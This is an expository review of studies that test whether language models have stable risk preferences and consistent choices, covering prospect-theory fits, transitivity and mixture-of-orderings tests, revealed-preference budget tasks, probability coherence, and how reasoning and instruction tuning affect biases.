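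Five models repeated the original gambles with words in the safer option, the riskier option or both. The table shows how the words affected loss aversion when they appeared in all three sets of gambles.

| Model | Percentages | Words in safer option | Words in riskier option | Words in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 2.26 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
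| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 0.95 | 2.01 | 1.82 |

Mistral appears almost indifferent to losses in one version and strongly averse to them in another. Llama's estimate looks stable only because it is always at the lower limit. With words in both options, the two models that had failed the criteria for fit quality met them, while Qwen 7B and 32B no longer did.

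In one version, Qwen 7B's exponent fell to the minimum of 0.01 and its pseudo-R² fell to zero. An exponent that low makes almost all gains equally valuable, so the formula predicts nearly random choices, and the low exponent is not evidence of extreme caution.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models reveal different preferences when the same uncertainty is expressed differently, but replacing the numbers with words often changed the probabilities. They scaled the probabilities that each pair of phrases stood for so that they added up to 100 percent. For Llama, 10 and 90 percent became "very unlikely" and "almost certain", which scale to 26 and 74 percent. The fit uses these new values, but the model no longer faces the same gambles. Some combinations are also strange. In place of 30 and 70 percent, Llama read that it was "likely" to win one amount and "almost certain" to win the other,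 although only one could happen.

Qwen 14B is a better test because its words scale to 11 and 32 percent, close to the 10 and 30 percent in the original gambles. With words in both options, its γ rose from 0.90 to 1.74, so a 10 percent chance would count as 2 percent instead of 12. Its original fit was poor, but the small mismatch in probabilities doesn't convincingly explain such a large change.

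### Token scores as utilities

For the seven openly available models, Buchanan and Foster could read the score of each answer letter directly, so they did not have to infer the strength of preference from repeated choices. They prove that a language model's sampling procedure matches the logit model for any number of options. The scores can therefore serve as the values in a *random utility model*, in which the chosen option is the one whose value plus noise is highest.

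This would be true even of a meaningless question, so Buchanan and Foster checked whether the scores behave like preferences in hundreds of choices between investment portfolios. Their *completeness index* is the probability that the model gives one of the permitted answers. Their *reflexivity index* uses two identical portfolios labeled A and B:

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

A model that splits its choices evenly scores 1, and one that picks A 95 percent of the time scores 0.10. A third index measures *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It is 1 if the odds of choosing one portfolio over another stay the same after the researchers add a third that is worse than both.

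| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Independence | Risk aversion β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
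| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.004 |

Most models do well on completeness, but none fully passes the other two tests. A high score on those two is not always good, because a model that chose by tossing a fair coin would score 1 on both. Llama 8B does best on both partly because it has the weakest preferences. A one-point difference in a portfolio's value changes its scores by only 0.04, compared with 1.5 for Gemma 4.

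The last column comes from a simpler formula than prospect theory:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and a positive β means risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. Suppose one portfolio returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30. With GPT-4o's β of 0.007, the formula gives the first a value of 4.1 and the second 3.0, so it predicts the cautious choice. With GPT-4o mini's β of 0.004, the values are 4.5 and 6.0, so it predicts the riskier one.

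The formula explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the seven open models' score gaps when Buchanan and Foster selected pairs of portfolios to make the estimates precise, but only 48 to 71 percent when the pairs were selected at random. The estimates of β differed by at most 12 percent between the two sets of pairs, so they don't seem to depend much on which portfolios the models were given.

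For some models, the fitted β depended on the wording. Presenting the same portfolios in a compact list lowered Llama 8B's β from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is close to risk neutrality, and Ministral's from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings tested. Asking four of the smaller models to explain their reasoning first lowered β in two and raised it in the other two.

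Position also affects choices between portfolios that differ. In 14 percent of cases where a higher return came with a higher risk, the open models picked the same position after the options were swapped. They did so in 42 percent of cases where the portfolios were nearly equal in value. A preference for a position can therefore leave an investor worse off, contrary to what Buchanan and Foster conclude from the identical portfolios.

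They also trained two versions of Llama 8B to follow the formula, with target values for β of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolios left out of the training, their estimates of β were 0.00009 and 0.00456. The method can therefore recover a preference that follows the formula, but this does not show that models without this training have such a preference.

### Predicting choices left out of the fit

A more demanding test is to fit the formula to some gambles and wordings, then predict the choice shares on others. The predictions need to be more accurate than those of simpler rules, such as expected value plus noise, or pure noise with the same choice share on every question. Another useful comparison is prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's human parameters and only the noise adjusted. If this version predicts a language model's choices as well as a version fitted to those choices, the model's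 bias probably resembles the human one in size as well as direction.

The test works only if the rules predict different answers to the questions. With the human parameters, a 10 percent chance of $100 is worth about $15 and a 90 percent chance is worth about $68. These values lead to the following predictions.

| Choice | Expected value | Human parameters | Habit of playing safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
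| Coin flip to win $100 or lose $50, or nothing | coin flip | nothing | nothing |
| 10% chance of $100, or a sure $12 | sure $12 | gamble | sure $12 |
| 90% chance of $100, or a sure $75 | gamble | sure $75 | sure $75 |

None of these studies ran the full comparison. Wang and colleagues compared prospect theory only with random guessing, on the same questions they had used to fit it. Buchanan and Foster tested predictions on new portfolios only for the two models they had trained. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o's certainty equivalents for gambles with only gains or only losses were almost identical to the gambles' expected values, so fitting prospect theory to them would add little.

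## Whether many choices fit together

A formula such as prospect theory can fit a model's choices poorly because the model has no stable preferences, or because its preferences follow a different formula. Consistency tests avoid this ambiguity by checking whether any preferences could have produced the answers. They work even when no single question has a right answer, but a model with foolish preferences can pass them because they only check whether the answers agree with each other.

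The simplest test is *transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Because a model's answers vary, researchers apply the test to choice shares. Write P(A,B) for the share of runs in which the model picks A over B, and suppose that it picks A over B and B over C at least half the time. The usual requirements are then

weak stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) ≥ 1/2

strong stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) ≥ the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C)

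A random utility model implies the strong version if every option has the same kind of independent noise. A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C, so A should beat C at least as often as it beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

A mixture, in which each run follows one of several orderings, has a different implication. The share of runs that rank A above B and B above C must be at least P(A,B) + P(B,C) − 1, and all of those runs also rank A above C. Therefore

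mixture of orderings: P(A,C) ≥ P(A,B) + P(B,C) − 1

Choice shares can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Mixture of orderings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 60% | 80% | yes | yes | yes |
| 70% | 60% | 55% | yes | no | yes |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | no | no | yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | yes | no | no |
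| 90% | 90% | 10% | no | no | no |

With shares of 60, 60 and 40 percent, the preferences are circular. A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a cycle, but if each option is chosen over the next equally often, that share can't exceed two-thirds.

### Cycles in seven open models

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise around a single ordering can explain the contradictions in models' choices. They asked seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment with human participants. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The models compared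 every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters labelling the items.

To allow for any shape of noise, the researchers calculated each item's average win rate and assumed only that a wider gap between two items' rates can't make the stronger item less likely to win. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices under this assumption to measure how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity by chance.

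The models' real choices fell further short in all 28 combinations of model and task, even within a single wording and option order. The extra shortfall was modest, averaging between 0.02 and 9.2 percentage points over all triples of items. But some contradictions were blatant. GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

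The test is approximate because it uses average win rates in place of unknown values, but it covers the logit model and every other random utility model with the same independent noise for each option. The random labels are a weaker control than they seem. In the published procedure, each pair of items gets two letters and keeps them in every wording and order. If a model tends to choose "A", the item with that letter has an advantage in that pair but not in others, and this alone can create a cycle. Chawla and colleagues did not test for this, and label effects are common in small models.

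### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that the models switch between orderings. They fitted a mixture of up to five, in which each run draws one ordering and then chooses by the logit model, except for occasional coin tosses. To summarize how many orderings a model uses, they calculated an effective number from the weight π of each one:

effective number = exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ)

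The human answers to the Moral Machine split across three orderings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent, which gives an effective number of about 2.6 orderings. The most common ordering favors children and pregnant women, and the second favors doctors, executives and others of high status.

| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
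| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | | | |

\* The fitting procedure did not settle reliably.

If different runs follow different rankings, the mixture of answers would be neither a bias nor random error. Taking the majority of many answers, the usual remedy for noise, would not work on it because it can produce a ranking that no single run followed.

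The best evidence for the mixture is how well it predicts new pairs. Chawla and colleagues fitted it to four-fifths of the pairs and predicted the rest. In most cases it did at least as well as a single ordering, and its advantage was largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine. Label effects that vary from pair to pair can't easily explain this, because they would not help predict new pairs. On jokes and populations the mixture gained little or nothing. They attribute this to choices that nearly follow a single ordering, but their own estimates reach 3.49 for jokes and 4.86 for populations.

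The mixture also leaves some contradictions unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations, the fit produced only one ordering, although the transitivity test had rejected a single ordering. In one of these, Gemma 4 on the Moral Machine, the ordering resembles the most common human one (rank correlation 0.68), but something else must cause the excess violations.

One possible cause is that a model compares different features in different pairs. It might compare the athlete and the executive by profession, but the old woman and the athlete by age. It could then contradict itself in the same way every time, with no change of ordering. Another possibility is that the noise is not independent. Two similar jokes, for example, may seem funnier or duller together. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this kind of noise from a mixture. Each run contained only one comparison,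 so the data can't show whether choices within one run would fit together.

A mixture of orderings can fit a model's answers well even if the individual orderings are not coherent points of view. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. Cities have only one true ranking by population, so these differences reflect unstable knowledge rather than conflicting values.

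The largest numbers in the table are the least certain. In simulations with known answers, the method recovered up to three orderings well but was less accurate with five, especially for the rarer ones. All seven models are small by current standards.

### Rankings of moral values

Wasson and colleagues tested larger models and found less support for mixtures. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick compared violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for others' physical well-being. For each comparison, the model had to say which of two one-sentence stories was morally worse. The stories came in six levels of severity, and Wasson and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the first token.

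In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ordering matched the more probable answer in every pair, a property called weak stochastic transitivity. Only 8 sets followed an ordering with at least 90 percent probability on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of orderings could reproduce the answer probabilities in 13 sets.

A result of 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. Seven principles allow 2,097,152 patterns of answers, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24 percent, fit an ordering, so a model that favored one principle at random in each pair would almost never pass.

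The low figure for mixtures is harder to interpret. The test allows any number of orderings, including those that represent the logit noise and coin tosses Chawla and colleagues added, so their model can't exactly reproduce the other 47 sets. But the test is very strict when a language model's choices are nearly certain. A language model that picks A over B and B over C 99 percent of the time, and A over C 95 percent of the time, follows one ordering almost perfectly. It still fails, because a mixture would have to pick A over C at least 98 percent of the time. Wasson and colleagues report only whether each set passed, so some failures may be this slight.

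Passing is not conclusive either, because the prompt format alone can produce a perfect ordering. If the prompts always list the principles in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first story ranks them in that sequence, and reversing every pair reverses the ranking. Grok's ranking nearly reversed in this way at the fourth level of severity, where physical harm fell from worst to second-least bad and most of the other principles also changed position. Across all models, changing the order of the stories changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases.

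When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ordering test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad. Gemini's average passed the mixture test although none of its 12 sets had. Averaging can create such consistency because any average of mixtures is also a mixture, and an average can fall within the limits even when the individual sets don't.

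The shared ranking may be more than an artifact of averaging, which is what Wasson and colleagues call it. Averaging over both orders also removes position effects, so it could reveal a preference that those effects had hidden. Human raters considered the physical harm worse than the disloyalty at every level of severity, so the models may agree simply because they recognized the worse story.

### Prices that no set of values explains

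Stated prices allow a stricter test because the amounts must be consistent as well as the ranking of the options. Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay at most $300 for one hotel room and $380 for another. If the rooms cost $200 and $250, the traveler gains $100 from the first and $130 from the second. The price of the second room would therefore have to rise by $30 to make the traveler indifferent between them. If the model gives $80 when asked directly for that increase, its answers are inconsistent.

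Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. Each prompt described a person's preferences, and each model answered 300 questions 15 times. The researchers then looked for the dollar values that best matched the average answers, allowing each item to have any value. For five models, no set of values matched all the answers in any of the nine combinations of item type and preference description. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true in four of the nine.

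| Model | Typical error, flights | Typical error, apartments | Typical error, hotels | Mismatches between the two kinds of question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 of 48 |
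| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 of 48 |

The errors are percentages of the listed prices. Qwen had the fewest reliable mismatches but the largest error on hotels, so its answers probably varied more, which makes a mismatch harder to detect. In 6 of the 48 comparisons, the mismatch changed Opus 4.8's choice, so that it favored one offer when it priced the items separately and the other when it compared the offers directly.

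Answers to the direct question were not always consistent either. The price difference between two offers should equal the sum of the differences between successive offers on a path from one to the other. Depending on the model, 6 to 69 percent of comparisons failed this check. In a small additional test, the error was larger when the path had 8 or 16 steps than when it had 2.

These results probably arise because the kind of question affects the value a model assigns. Variation between runs can't easily explain them, because even if a model valued the rooms differently in each run, the average difference between the rooms would still equal the difference between their average values. Random errors that average out in dollars can't explain the results either. The test assumes that a dollar matters equally at any price, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues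 also used only one wording for each kind of question. They didn't test people, so it is unclear whether people would be more consistent.

A gap between selling and buying prices also suggests that values depend on the question. People usually demand more to sell an object they own than they would pay for it, which is known as the endowment effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found a systematic gap in the opposite direction in every model tested. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, would sell everyday items such as mugs and notebooks for $5.17 on average but pay $7.89 for them.

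### The axioms of expected utility

Tak and colleagues also tested the four axioms that together imply expected utility.

| Axiom | What it requires | How they tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The chooser can compare any two options | Ask the same question with the options in both orders |
| Transitivity | Preferences contain no cycles | Ask for all three comparisons among three options |
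| Continuity | Some mix of a better and a worse prize is as good as the middle prize | Offer $20 for certain or a chance of $30 (otherwise $10), and raise the chance in steps of 5 points |
| Independence | Adding the same third prospect to both options does not change the preference | Repeat a choice after mixing both options with a third |

In the continuity test, for example, a consistent model should switch from the certain $20 to the gamble only once as the chance of winning rises. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. Telling a model to feel an emotion such as fear or anger made it slightly less consistent.

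The improvement is good evidence that reasoning reduces contradictions, but the tests provide little evidence about the Allais paradox. The prompts for the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximize monetary gain, so a model could pass by calculating. In one independence question, almost any preference for more money gives the right answer, because the choice is between a 67 percent chance of $30 and a 67 percent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

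A different weakness of the completeness test is that it counts a habit of picking the first option as a failure to compare the options. The models may also misread such questions. Qwen3-4B chose $30 over $20, but first considered answering that it was indifferent because an AI can't receive money.

### Probabilities that do not add up

Beliefs can also contradict each other. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested whether language models' repeated answers followed probability rules of the kind that Costello and Watts had applied to people's judgments. The answers often broke the rules, and they did so in systematic ways that resembled people's errors.

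The answers also varied most for events with moderate probabilities and least for those near 0 or 100 percent, as people's do. Counting a few recalled cases, as in Costello and Watts's theory, would produce this pattern. If an event has probability p, an estimate from n cases has variance p(1 − p)/n, which is highest when p is 50 percent. Zhu and Griffiths link the models to the Bayesian Sampler, a related theory in which people combine such a count with a prior expectation. For example, if the prior adds one success and one failure, a count of 1 success in 10 cases gives an estimate of (1 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 17 percent. The pattern of variation alone is weak evidence for this theory, because estimates near the end of a scale have less room to vary.

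More recent models still contradict themselves. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

If the chance of rain is 30 percent, and a train is late 50 percent of the time when it rains and 10 percent when it doesn't, the overall chance of a late train must be 0.15 + 0.07 = 22 percent. A model that gives the first three figures but a different overall chance is incoherent. The least coherent model was about 4.5 times as incoherent as the most coherent one. The lasting contradictions were tied to particular questions, which random noise would not produce, and they tended to occur where the answers were wrong. They were unrelated to how long a model reasoned, so the benefit of reasoning that Tak and colleagues found may not extend to beliefs.

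### Near-perfect scores in budget tasks

Language models appear much more consistent, in this same sense, on budget tasks. Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend on each of two trips. On the first trip, apples cost $2 and bread costs $1, and the shopper buys 5 apples and 2 loaves. On the second, apples cost $1 and bread costs $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 5 loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $9, so the first purchase implies that the shopper prefers 5 apples and 2 loaves, and the second implies the reverse.

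The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* rules out such contradictions. If a chooser's purchases show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that basket X is at least as good as basket Y, then X must have cost at least the whole budget when the chooser bought Y. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that, by a theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat, purchases satisfy this axiom exactly when some utility function that increases with each good could explain them all.

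*Afriat's efficiency index* measures how serious the contradictions are. It counts a basket as an affordable alternative only if the basket cost no more than a certain fraction of the budget, and the score is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper scores 9/12, or 0.75, and a shopper without contradictions scores 1.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average scores were above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four models. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates. In the risk task, each account had a 50 percent chance of being the one that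 paid. In the sharing task, one account belonged to another player.

| Model | Risk | Sharing | Risk, all rounds in one prompt | Sharing, all rounds in one prompt | Risk, multiple choice | Sharing, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.841 | 0.756 | 0.853 | 0.936 |
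| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.739 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 0.916 |

Average human consistency scores in comparable experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for sharing. The two smaller models scored much lower when they had to answer all 25 rounds at once or pick from a list.

A high score means little unless random choices would score lower. With only the two shopping trips, someone who divided the money at random would avoid a contradiction 89 percent of the time and score 0.98 on average. More budgets make the test harder, because each new one can conflict with any of the others, and 25 rounds contain 300 pairs. Wang, Yao and colleagues simulated random allocations over 25 rounds. These scored significantly lower than all four models, so random choice can't explain the models' scores.

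A model can score 1 by following a simple habit, such as putting all its points into the first account, always dividing them equally, or always picking the account with the better rate. Only the numbers change from round to round, so a model that is sensitive to wording can still do well. Because the probability in the risk task is always 50 percent, the task can't reveal the Allais or common-ratio effects, which appear when probabilities change.

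The index also measures how much a contradiction costs rather than how often one occurs. A chooser whose preferences form a cycle among nearly equal options can therefore score close to 1. Andrews notes that the score can even be exactly 1 despite a violation, if one basket would have cost exactly the budget available for another.

Memory may explain much of the difference from the tests with cycles. In the standard version of the budget task, the model answered all 25 rounds in one conversation and could see its earlier answers, so it could keep to whatever rule it had started with. Chawla and colleagues asked for each comparison separately. A model that followed a different ordering in each run would contradict itself in their test but could still score 1 in every budget conversation.

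## Comparing models, training stages and internal workings

Studies that found consistent choices often tested different models from studies that found contradictions, which could explain some of their disagreement. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) looked into this by giving the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

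The experiment used three pairs of gambles, once with amounts to win and once with the same amounts to lose.

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | a certain 3,500 | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Some prompts stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, from which the model had to work out the odds. The researchers also swapped the options and varied whether the model had to explain its choice. This produced 324 questions, and each model answered each one ten times at temperature 1. For each question, the researchers compared how often the model chose each option with how often the human participants did, and with the choice that would maximize expected payoff.

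The leading models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff maximizer. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational, had correlations below 0.5. None of the seven closely resembled people. The highest correlation with the human answers was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The human answers had a correlation of only 0.14 with the payoff maximizer.

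Expected utility theory allows for caution, so a model's choices can correlate weakly with those of a payoff maximizer without being errors. Swapping the order of the options is a more informative test. It hardly affected the reasoning models' choices but strongly affected those of the conversational models, so many of the conversational models' apparent preferences were partly artifacts of the format.

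Ge and colleagues also report that the conversational models reacted strongly to the gain and loss frames, while the reasoning models and people did not. But their measure gives a perfect score to any chooser who switches options when gains become losses. A payoff maximizer switches because the option with the higher expected gain also has the higher expected loss. Someone who takes a sure gain but gambles to avoid a sure loss also switches, and this is the human bias Kahneman and Tversky described. A person who takes the certain amount both times gets the worst possible score, although expected utility theory allows this. The measure therefore can't show that people are immune to framing.

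People may also score well because they disagreed with one another. If half of them choose each option on every question, the choice share stays the same whatever the order or frame, and the group looks perfectly consistent. The human answers were closer to an even split than the models' answers. When the researchers fitted prospect theory to the gambles with stated probabilities, people's choices between losses came out almost random. No model could correlate highly with such choices, so the low correlations are weak evidence that the models lack human-like biases.

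The three pairs of gambles also limit the conclusions. The first pair is the second question in Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais problem, with the prizes divided by 25, and the second pair closely resembles the first question of their common-ratio problem. The other half of each problem is missing, so the experiment can't test for the Allais effect or the common-ratio effect. Three pairs are too few to estimate attitudes to risk. The same human answers gave an exponent of 0.04 (extreme caution) in one version of prospect theory and 0.87 (close to risk neutrality) in another.

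The payoff histories made every leading model less like the payoff maximizer, whereas people came closer to maximizing. The change was moderate for the leading reasoning models but large for the conversational models and the smaller open reasoning models. Part of the change may be poor arithmetic, since models can easily miscount payoffs in a list. However, many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, which suggests that the length of the list was not the main problem.

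The split between the two groups could explain why studies of older chatbots tend to find unstable choices and studies of newer models find steadier ones. But it may apply mainly to gambles that can be settled by calculation. In Payne's championship scenario, the reasoning model o3 shifted toward risk along with the other models.

### What separates the two groups

Ge and colleagues compared two versions of each of three open models (Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 30B and Olmo 3 7B), one trained to reason through mathematics and the other trained for conversation. For each model, only the mathematical version behaved like the other reasoning models. They conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups.

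The developers of Olmo 3 also released copies of the model from three successive stages of training. The model first learns to imitate example answers, then learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally is rewarded for answers that a program can check. Ge and colleagues found no systematic change after the first stage, so they suspect that the first stage causes the split.

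The conversational Olmo 7B complicates this explanation because it began as a copy of the reasoning version after its first stage of training. It had already been trained on the reasoning examples, and further training on conversational answers seems to have undone their effect on its choices. Whether a model works through the problem before choosing may matter more than what it has learned about mathematics. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same model the gambles with its reasoning switched on and off.

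The explanation prompts asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation. A model that answers in that order chooses before it explains, so these prompts do not test the effect of reasoning before choosing. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the payoff maximizer, but they were often further from it with a mathematical explanation than with the one-sentence one.

### Biases before and after instruction tuning

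Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection (pretraining), then usually train it further on instructions and suitable responses (instruction tuning). *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared three human biases in models before and after instruction tuning. One was the certainty effect, tested with variations on the common-ratio problem. The score is the share of answers choosing the safer option when it is certain, minus the share choosing it when both options are risky.

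| Model family | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 (davinci-002), 0.67 (davinci-003) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Kahneman and Tversky's subjects would score 0.45, since 80 percent of them took the sure amount and 35 percent took the safer gamble. Davinci-003's score was thus in the same direction as theirs and larger, though it fell to 0.43 when the prompt included an example of an unrelated choice. The increase in T5 was too small to rule out chance.

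Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies these biases. However, a score near zero before tuning doesn't mean that the model chose rationally. In tests of another of the three biases, the untuned GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. A model that ignores the options can't respond to whether one of them is certain, so tuning may have produced the bias by making the model respond to their content.

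Mistral's results support this. When the prompt included a few unrelated examples to show the format, the untuned model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's. The untuned model could evidently produce the bias without further training. The untuned T5 and GPT-3 models' scores stayed near their original values with such examples, so this explanation may not cover every case.

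### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning on biases. They took two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and tuned each separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and some starting values, and then measured 32 biases in every tuned model. The models with the most similar biases should share instruction data if the instructions cause the biases, or a pretrained model if pretraining does.

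Some biases were close to zero with one training seed and much stronger with another, although the model and the data were the same. In a comparison of one tuned model with one untuned model, a difference caused by the seed can therefore look like an effect of the data. Rerunning the prompt would not reveal this, because the seed's effect is fixed once training ends.

To compare the two causes, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between models. The silhouette score in the table is 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 if the models are no closer to their own group than to the other.

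| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Pretraining clearly matters more than the choice of instruction data, and the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. But Itzhak and colleagues overstate this result when they say that biases are mainly shaped by pretraining. Models fine-tuned from different pretrained models were only 12 percent further apart than models fine-tuned from the same one, and a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Most of the variation between these models comes from other sources, including the seeds. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so "pretraining" here includes every difference between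 the original models.

The results on single biases are more persuasive. Instruction tuning had strengthened the certainty effect in T5 but pushed it the other way in OLMo, from 0.00 to −0.13. After the swap, most versions of each model kept their original direction on this bias and on one form of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Because these directions mostly held across new training data and new seeds, they are hard to attribute to chance. The OLMo result also shows that instruction tuning does not always make a model more human-like.

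Neither study contradicts the finding about mathematical training. The swap replaced one general-purpose set of instructions with another, which may change a model much less than training it to reason at length.

### Whether longer reasoning makes errors less consistent

Hägele and colleagues reported that the share of error due to variance rose with longer reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. So even if reasoning makes choices between gambles steadier, it may not make errors more consistent in general.

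Harder questions require more reasoning, which alone could explain this. The researchers therefore split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the half with longer reasoning. But giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced that share in all but one model.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, variance's share of the error fell on easy questions but stayed the same or grew on the hardest ones.

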